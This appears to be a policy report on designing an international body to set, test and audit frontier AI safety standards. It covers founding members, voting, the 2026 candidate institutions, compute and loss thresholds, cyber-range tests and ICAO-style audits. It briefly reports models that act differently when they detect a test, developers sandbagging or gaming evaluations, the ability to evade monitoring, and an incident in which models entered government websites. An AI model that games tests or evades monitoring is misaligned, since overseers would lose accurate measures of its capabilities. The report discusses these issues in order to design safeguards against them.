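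Trager and colleagues reply that states should pursue military agreements in parallel, but should not wait for those agreements to succeed before setting civilian rules. Military systems depend on civilian technology, so civilian standards would improve them indirectly. Inspectors and regulators would also gain experience that could help with later military agreements.

This is a good argument for starting with civilian AI, but a government could still pass its audit and then move its most advanced training run to the defence ministry, where the certificate would not apply. The founders could reduce this risk by exempting only systems that are exclusively military, as the EU does, so that a model with civilian customers stays under the rules. They could also require members to declare the size of exempt data centres without having to open them to inspectors.

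The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, does not apply to military aircraft, but it requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military ones. An AI agreement could similarly require states to prevent military systems from escaping into civilian networks. Compliance would be hard to check, but a government that broke the rule would at least be violating a commitment it had made.

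### Who should be in at the start

The founders could invite every state, begin with the United States and China, form a club of states with frontier developers, or gather a coalition of governments that already agree. The table compares the options, with shares of computing capacity based on the UN panel's estimate.

| Founders | Speed | Legitimacy | Share of capacity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
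| All UN members | Usually slow | Highest | All of it, if everyone joins |
| United States and China | Fast if both are willing | Low among excluded states | About 90 per cent |
| Club of frontier states | Moderate | Low to moderate | At least 90 per cent |
| Coalition without the two leaders | Fast | Moderate | At most 10 per cent |

A large founding group can reach agreement quickly. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But the Soviet Union stayed away and did not join ICAO until 1970. Western airlines could fly safely without it for those 26 years. An AI organisation without China or the United States would be much less useful, because the missing state could be the one running the dangerous experiment.

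Trager and colleagues add that the great powers had more compatible interests in aviation and nuclear energy than they have in AI. All the nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In AI, some governments may see monitoring as a chance to learn about a rival's best firms. This makes a universal negotiation riskier, since any dispute between the two leading powers could hold up every other country.

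A small founding group can widen later. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could be enough to begin. The fuller proposal adds that preparations by a small group may help a broad negotiation, because a state that blocks the larger agreement can no longer prevent all agreement. A small group could also apply stricter rules to its own members, on top of a global minimum.

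In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central institution has more political weight than many separate forums and is more efficient. If designed well, it can also discourage *forum shopping*, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body is likely to decide in its favour. But central institutions can be slow and hard to reform, and the stricter their rules, the fewer states will join. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one that states could not easily replace might be worse than many separate forums.

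AI governance has so far been fragmented. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described the field in 2023 as a *regime complex*, a web of overlapping institutions with mostly non-binding rules. The organisation does not have to replace these institutions. It could centralise the few tasks that need a single answer, such as setting the safety standard and judging who meets it, and leave copyright, privacy and employment to other bodies. A narrow mandate would also limit the harm from a mistake in the organisation's design.

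The best founding group is therefore probably a small one that includes both the United States and China, reserves some seats for states without frontier developers, and publishes the conditions on which others can join. If either the United States or China refuses, a coalition without it can still test the standards and audit its own members. But that coalition could not give the two rivals the assurance they need in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to.

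### Treaty, informal body or industry body

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments and inspections in the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. But it is hard to make commitments legally binding quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect only in April 1997, a long delay given how fast AI changes.

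In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some international agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and others on presidential authority alone. The last route is the fastest, but the next president can usually abandon such an agreement more easily. China and other members would have to consider how long the United States was likely to stay in the agreement.

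Founders can make a treaty's technical standards easier to update and begin work before the treaty takes effect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps its technical standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention. Two-thirds of its governing council can adopt an annex, which takes effect unless a majority of member states object. Governments also created a provisional aviation organisation that worked from 1945 until the convention took effect in 1947. An AI treaty could put stable duties in its main text and tests in an annex, and a temporary secretariat could start work while parliaments debated ratification.

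FATF shows how much states can do without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989, and it operates under a political mandate and decides by consensus. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. FATF cannot legally compel a government to change its laws, but its members assess one another and publish the results, which banks and governments can then act on.

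Trager and colleagues think an AI organisation could work in the same way, because members' own trade laws would give its standards force. They add that ISO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, were also founded without treaties. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists not needing a treaty among the plan's advantages.

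This form suits audits of regulators, because a government can invite the auditors and show them its files. It suits data centre inspections less well, because inspectors without a legal right of entry need permission each time, and a state can withhold it just when they have found something suspicious. A member can also leave an informal body at once, whereas a state that withdraws from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty must give three months' notice, and that much warning could be valuable in an AI race.

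Industry could found a body faster still. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit organisation, administers part of the internet's naming system. Trager and colleagues consider it effective but note frequent complaints that it lacks legitimate oversight. FINRA can discipline American brokers because federal law backs it. There is no world government to back an international body for AI developers in the same way, so several national governments would need to make membership compulsory at the same time.

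The organisation could take a mixed form, like Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries and has governments, companies and civil society groups on its board. For AI, companies could contribute to technical drafts while governments kept the final vote, since a firm should not decide whether its own regulator has passed an audit. The founders could begin with an informal body that audits regulators, and negotiate a treaty to grant the powers needed for inspections.

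### Voting, money and staff

Under consensus, each member can block a decision, so one government can delay a standard for as long as it likes. Trager and colleagues observe that consensus in practice tends to give powerful states more influence, which makes it attractive to the states the organisation most needs. Majority voting is faster, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of small states impose limits on its developers.

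Weighting votes by economic size is a common compromise, but weighting them by computing capacity would be a poor choice for an AI body. On the UN panel's figures, the United States would have 75 of every 100 votes, China 15 and everyone else 10. The United States could pass anything alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. If decisions needed 80 votes, it could outvote China with half of the other countries' votes. China could block a decision on its own only if the requirement were above 85 votes, and the rest of the world together could do so only if it were above 90.

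A *double majority* would produce a fairer result more openly. A standard might pass if two-thirds of all members supported it, including both the United States and China. Each of these two countries would have a veto, but they could not impose standards on the other members by themselves. The vetoes would slow new standards, so the founders could keep existing ones in force until members agreed on a replacement. Decisions about whether a member has broken the rules need a different procedure, because no state should be able to veto a finding against itself.

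Permanent seats also need care, because the states that lead in AI today may not lead in ten years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons combine wide representation with additional or permanent powers for technically advanced states, and suggests a similar balance for AI. The holders of the IAEA's guaranteed seats can change as the technology does, because the outgoing board chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology to fill them. An AI board could do the same, but it would first have to agree how to measure "most advanced", since computing capacity, the number of frontier developers and the quality of models would give different lists.

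A multi-stakeholder body can also divide its members into chambers with equal voting power, so that companies cannot win by sending more delegates. The Forest Stewardship Council does this with environmental, social and economic chambers. In an AI organisation, chambers for companies, researchers and civil society could advise on standards or delay weak ones, even if only states had the final vote.

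The founders should also prevent any member from controlling the organisation through its budget. Compulsory contributions, capped for each state, are more dependable than donations, which a government can stop after an unwelcome audit. Developers could pay fees, as brokers do to FINRA, but the fees should not depend on audit results. The staff also need protection from control by members. Trager and colleagues consider a permanent, independent secretariat important to an organisation's credibility and effectiveness.

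Recruiting staff may be harder than raising funds, because most people who know how to test frontier systems work for a few companies that pay far more than international organisations do. Temporary postings from companies and national institutes would fill some gaps, but an expert who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Trager and colleagues suggest limited terms and regional quotas for staff. Quotas would help the organisation's reputation but shrink an already small pool of candidates for the most technical jobs.

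### The candidates of 2026

No existing or planned body has both the right members and the right powers. The table shows what the main candidates lack.

| Candidate | Who takes part | Main role | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 UN members | Assessing evidence; discussion | Power to set or check standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Promoting cooperation and governance | The United States |
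| Network of national AI institutes | Public testing bodies | Making evaluations comparable | Authority over states; China |
| US-China dialogue | The two leading AI powers | Discussion and incident warnings | Standards; a role for other states |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned industry self-regulation | Legal compulsion; Chinese developers |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Asking for a possible new institution | An institution; the United States and China |

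The UN has the widest membership but the least power. Its Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July and will meet again in New York in 2027. The dialogue could give a standards organisation legitimacy by endorsing its principles, and the UN's scientific panel could advise the organisation on risks. Both would need a new mandate to run audits.

China has supported a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, among them Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement on 16 July to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. This gives the organisation a firmer legal basis than the other new initiatives have. Xinhua reports broad aims of promoting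 cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but these do not include auditing regulators or inspecting developers.

The organisation's location is also a problem, because American officials are unlikely to trust a compliance body based in Shanghai, just as Chinese officials would distrust one in Washington. China would have similar reason to distrust the US-led forum that governments discussed at the G7 meeting in Évian. FATF began in the G7 too, and a G7 forum could agree on standards quickly among allies, but China would have had no part in founding it.

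The US-China dialogue does have both leaders, and it grew out of economic diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

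The U.S.-China AI dialogue has a thin legal basis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments also use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's foreign ministry calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

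The next round was due in November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date or said who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what the recipient should do with one. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel would not have helped Australia in June either, since it carries warnings only between Washington and Beijing.

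The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models comes closest to describing the organisation's mandate. The text published by the President of Finland asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. The signatories extend beyond the West and include the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Kazakhstan has joined both the Call and the Shanghai organisation. But without the United States and China, the signatories' countries can have at most about a tenth of the large-scale computing capacity.

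Some of them went further in Paris on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. It is still open to signatures, and official lists of signatories differ. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols and risk assessments. They also gave a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a group of national AI safety institutes. The network could supply an international organisation with test methods and trained staff.

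The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could contribute technical drafts, because its founders build some of the systems the standards would cover. It should not make the final decision on whether those drafts are strict enough. So far, American law does not require developers to obey the authority, which would also matter to foreign governments.

Among existing groups, the G20 probably has the membership that best fits the organisation's needs, since it includes the United States, China, the EU and several large developing countries. Britain holds its next presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reports. The G20 could found an informal body, much as the G7 founded FATF, and the new body could start by auditing regulators and setting a common definition of a reportable incident. Washington's plan to rally G20 members against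 new oversight bodies is the main obstacle.

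## Writing standards that can be checked and kept up to date

Any group of founding governments could probably agree that developers should not release a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. An assessor could not check that rule, because honest experts might disagree about whether a system is dangerous or its safeguards are adequate. The rule also would not cover a system that a company uses only internally. To turn this norm into a standard, the drafters have to specify the harm, the duty, who must comply, what evidence counts, and what result is a pass.

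### From a norm to testable claims

"Dangerous" covers too many harms for a single test. Drafters could begin with one, such as a person with little skill using an AI system to break into a well-defended company network. A harm this specific gives testers something definite to try, though biological weapons would need a separate standard.

The duty could be a ban on systems with this ability, a requirement to test and report, or permission to release them if the safeguards work. The norm implies the last of these. But a duty that starts at public release starts too late, since the OpenAI models that entered Australian government websites in June were still being trained and evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover a developer's internal use of its systems as well as its products. The drafters could therefore replace "release"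 with "any use outside an isolated test environment, including by the developer's own staff".

The definition of who is covered has to work even when developers try to avoid it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which computing work makes AI more capable. They wanted a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They also preferred to include some harmless work rather than miss work that matters. The same preference makes sense here, because the time and money a developer spends on an unnecessary test are small compared with the harm other people could suffer if a necessary test is missed.

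With these choices made, the drafters can divide the norm into five claims. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the developer has declared every covered system, including internal ones | Computing records and staff interviews | The assessor finds no undeclared system |
| **Testing:** outsiders tested the final version, with safeguards off, before anyone used it outside the test environment | Test logs and a digital fingerprint of the version | 300 attempts to break into a defended practice network, all reported; if any succeeds, the next three claims apply |
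| **Safeguards:** the safeguards stop people from getting help with attacks | Outside experts' attempts to get round them | None of 300 new attempts produces a working attack |
| **Security:** thieves cannot copy the system and remove its safeguards | A mock break-in within the past six months | The intruders do not reach the model's files |
| **Response:** the developer notices misuse and stops it | An unannounced exercise with planted misuse | Staff block the account within 24 hours |

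The figure of 300 attempts comes from a calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably possible after n failures, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. After ten failures, the true rate could still be 26 per cent, and a criminal can keep trying. After 300 failures, it is unlikely to be above 1 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do, so repeating the same clumsy attack 300 times would prove very little.

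Martin and Kelly claim that people can verify, report and independently audit limits on frontier AI. Drafters can use these three conditions to check their own work. The statement "The system is safe" meets none of them. The testing claim meets all three, because the developer can report the attempts, outsiders can repeat them, and an auditor can compare the logs with the fingerprint. The safeguards claim is harder to check, because experts can prove that a safeguard fails but not that nobody will ever find a way round it. Their thesis is therefore more convincing about the steps a developer takes than about whether those steps keep the public safe.

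### Process standards and performance standards

A *process standard* requires a developer to have a procedure and follow it. For example, the developer might have to write a safety framework, name the person who can stop a release, and record each decision. A *performance standard* requires a result, such as an attack success rate below 1 per cent, and leaves the method to the developer.

Process standards are useful when nobody knows how to measure a risk, and assessors can check them mostly from documents and interviews. But they are easy to satisfy on paper. A developer can write a framework so vague that no decision would violate it, or loosen the framework a week before a release that it would have blocked. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The organisation could make evasion harder by requiring numerical limits in each framework and barring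 changes to them while a release decision is pending. Auditors could also ask for cases in which the framework changed a decision. If a developer has released twenty systems and cannot produce one such case, its framework may have no effect on its decisions.

Companies can game performance standards by preparing for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could submit a weakened version of its system, train it on leaked test questions, or make little effort to bring out its abilities. Researchers have also found models that behave differently when a task looks like a test, which could distort the results even if the developer is honest.

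Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measurements instead of approving the company's, and that they keep the company from gaming the criteria. In the example, testers could keep the practice network secret, then buy access to the released system and test it again. Any difference between the two results would need an explanation.

How much an assessor can trust a result also depends on access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. An early performance standard would therefore depend partly on the developer's honesty, and each published result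 should state which level of assurance the auditors reached.

### Where the duties should begin

A *threshold* is a measured level at which a duty begins. Training compute is the most common measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

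The weakness of compute thresholds became clearer on 4 December, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on 10²⁶ had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models and would burden smaller companies.

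McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. An efficient developer can build a dangerous model with far less compute than another developer uses to build a harmless one. Lowering the compute threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for light duties, such as registering a model and running a short screening test, but a poor trigger for demanding ones.

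*Capability tests* measure something closer to the danger, but they can be run only after the developer has built the system, and they become less useful as systems improve. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent when researchers published the test in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

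A test that AI systems can now pass is a particular problem for safety standards, because developers use failed tests as evidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that the leading companies justify releases partly by using such evidence to put an upper limit on risk. Once systems pass every available test, the results no longer support any upper limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the evaluation group METR has the same difficulty with tests of AI research skills.

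### The proposal to limit perplexity

AI systems are not about to reach the best possible score on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage of N words or word fragments and records the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to each one before seeing it. The *loss* is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

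In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it for industry-wide limits (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Developers would base the limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal includes a duty and a measure, but no pass criterion. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman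 did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the exchange of data and published Anthropic's loss figures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that developers measure loss after *pretraining*, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but before *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for completing tasks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

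| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that his other two objections concern incentives. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. And if the limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The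 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further worry that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan's main objection uses OpenAI's own loss figures, and o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 is large. These are good reasons not to use loss as the only limit. They are weaker objections to Pachocki's proposal, which allowed for other measurements, and Lorica notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so the organisation would need a common, secret set of texts to compare their results.

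Kaplan would track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Loss could still serve as a warning sign alongside these measures. It gives a lower bound on capability, so a very low loss is a good reason to demand more tests, though assessors shouldn't skip tests because the loss is high. In the cyberattack example, compute would determine which developers register their systems, the break-in test would determine which systems need safeguards, and the assessor would repeat the test with more effort if the loss were unexpectedly low.

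### What existing AI standards require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed official text for frontier developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

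The code is mostly a process standard, since developers propose their own risk limits and the AI Office judges whether they are good enough. Some parts are as precise as the claims in the table, such as the deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. The organisation could copy those deadlines with little change. The risk limits would be harder to copy, because two developers can both follow the code and accept different levels of danger.

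ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is broader and less demanding. A company can be certified by showing that it sets objectives for its use of AI, assesses the risks, and keeps improving its procedures. This may help a hospital that buys AI software. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a system can be, so a certified developer could still release one that helps criminals attack hospitals.

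The EU's experience also shows that a law can be delayed when it depends on unfinished standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which is partly why the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk uses. An international organisation could avoid this by having its secretariat write an interim standard that applies automatically if the drafting committee is late. Companies that dislike the interim standard would then gain nothing by slowing down the committee.

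### How aviation and shipping revise their rules

A state can depart from a standard in an annex to the Chicago Convention, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, a process called *notification of differences*. When ICAO's council amends a standard, states have 60 days to do this. Other states can then decide how to treat that state's airlines.

ICAO lets states depart from a standard if they notify it of the difference. This keeps reluctant states inside the system and makes their departures visible, but in an AI agreement it would also let the United States or China opt out of the testing duty by sending a letter. Some states fail to notify ICAO at all, so the absence of a notice does not prove compliance. An AI agreement could allow differences on reporting forms and deadlines but forbid them on a few core duties.

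An ICAO standard typically takes about two years to go from its first technical review to the date it applies, and it can take longer even after a disaster. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the council adopted a standard for tracking aircraft in November 2015, and the standard applied from November 2018. Yet in February 2016 the council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, with effect from 1 April. The ban could take effect within weeks because the detailed rules on dangerous goods are in technical instructions, which are easier to change than the annexes.

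The International Maritime Organization (IMO) updates the technical rules of the main ship safety convention by *tacit acceptance*. Once its members adopt an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects to a successful amendment is not bound by it. An older version of the convention required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment expressly, which made it almost impossible to keep the rules current.

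Tacit acceptance still takes at least 18 months, because states have at least a year to object and then six months to prepare. After the attacks of September 2001, IMO members adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. If an AI organisation adopted the tonnage rule but counted computing capacity instead of tonnage, the United States could block every amendment alone, so counting states would be safer.

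| Procedure | Typical time |
|---|---|
| ICAO annex | About two years from technical review to application |
| ICAO technical instructions, urgent change | Weeks |
| IMO tacit acceptance | At least 18 months after adoption |
| ISO/IEC standard | About three years from proposal to publication |
| EU code of practice | About ten months of drafting |

### Keeping the tests ahead of the systems

Most of these procedures would have been too slow for AI in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved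 it, but on 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new models solved Zero Energy, a test that experts had spent five months building, on the first attempt. The fastest run cost about $50. The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The results show how quickly a test can lose its value, although they do not show that members of the public could use the models to break into any company, because the models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders. If an IMO-style body had adopted The Last Ones as its official test in April, the amendment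 would not have taken effect before October 2027.

Tests in an annex to the founding agreement would therefore still be too slow to change. The annex could define the harm and the pass criterion, while a separate technical list named the approved ranges. A committee of testers could change the list within weeks, as ICAO's council did for batteries. States may hesitate to accept changes they have not voted on, so the committee should not be able to add harms or lower the pass criterion.

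Each test also needs an expiry date and a rule for what happens when no replacement is ready. The safest rule would treat every new system as dangerous until a valid test shows otherwise. Some harmless systems would then face unnecessary safeguards, but developers would have a reason to help build new tests, whereas the opposite rule would reward them for letting old ones expire. A good range can take five months to build, and an AI system can beat it in five hours, so the organisation would also need to keep several unused ranges in reserve.

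Audit results go out of date as well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For example, a pass could lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American proposal, would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and to report major changes within four business days. Automated research is the development most likely to make a standard outdated before its scheduled review, so the organisation could use these reports to decide when to review a standard early.

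### Keeping companies and states from writing rules for themselves

Relying on the developers' own experts risks *capture*, in which a regulated group shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Capture can produce weak rules, or strict ones that mainly hurt competitors. Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposed an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Sacks suspects capture through strict rules that hurt competitors. In October he attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written, warning that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

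McCandlish replied in December that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains its models efficiently and more of them would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That is some evidence of good faith, but it does not answer Sacks, because a rule that applies equally to all companies can still give larger ones an advantage. If testing a system costs $5 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. The organisation could charge for its tests in proportion to revenue, and start with a cheap screening test that lets most small developers avoid the full one.

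Governments can capture standards too, by favouring requirements that their own developers already meet. A Chinese delegation might support a security rule that suits state-run data centres, and an American delegation might support one designed around American cloud providers. To expose this, the secretariat could test each draft on systems from at least two countries and publish the findings before the vote. Wherever a good test exists, it could also specify the outcome a developer must achieve instead of the method, so that nobody has to buy a particular country's technology to comply.

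The drafting of the EU code shows the limits of an open procedure. Independent experts chaired the work, nearly 1,000 participants could comment, and the public could read successive drafts. Campaign groups still complained that the large developers had separate workshops. Developers also had influence because the code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

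An international organisation should therefore disclose every meeting with a developer and explain any change that weakens a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and the same rules would suit the people who write the standards. They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. For the cyberattack standard, the most important protection would be for public institutes to build the practice networks and keep them secret from every developer, including those whose engineers helped to draft the rule.

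## Auditing national regulators

A standard takes effect only when a government writes it into law and a regulator applies it to developers. The organisation can check both by auditing the state's laws and its regulator, leaving the regulator to examine the developers. Jurisdictional certification depends on this arrangement, which two organisations already use. ICAO has audited aviation regulators since 1999, and FATF's members have assessed one another's defences against money laundering since the 1990s.

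The Paris Agreement on climate change relies more on self-reporting. Each state chooses its own target and reports on its progress every two years. Outside experts review the reports, but the agreement requires the reviews to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", and the experts do not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. A government can therefore do very little and still meet its reporting obligations. By contrast, ICAO and FATF auditors apply a common standard, visit the country, expect the government to prove that it complies, and mark the state down if the evidence is missing.

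### How ICAO audits a state

The auditors in ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme work through a list of *protocol questions*, which numbered 790 in the audits of 2022 to 2024. For example, they might check whether the regulator has a method for deciding how many inspectors it needs. Each question belongs to a technical area, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight *critical elements*, the parts that every oversight system should have. A state's score, called *effective implementation*, is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

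The table describes the eight elements in plain words. The averages cover 159 states and come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities with clear duties and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
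| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

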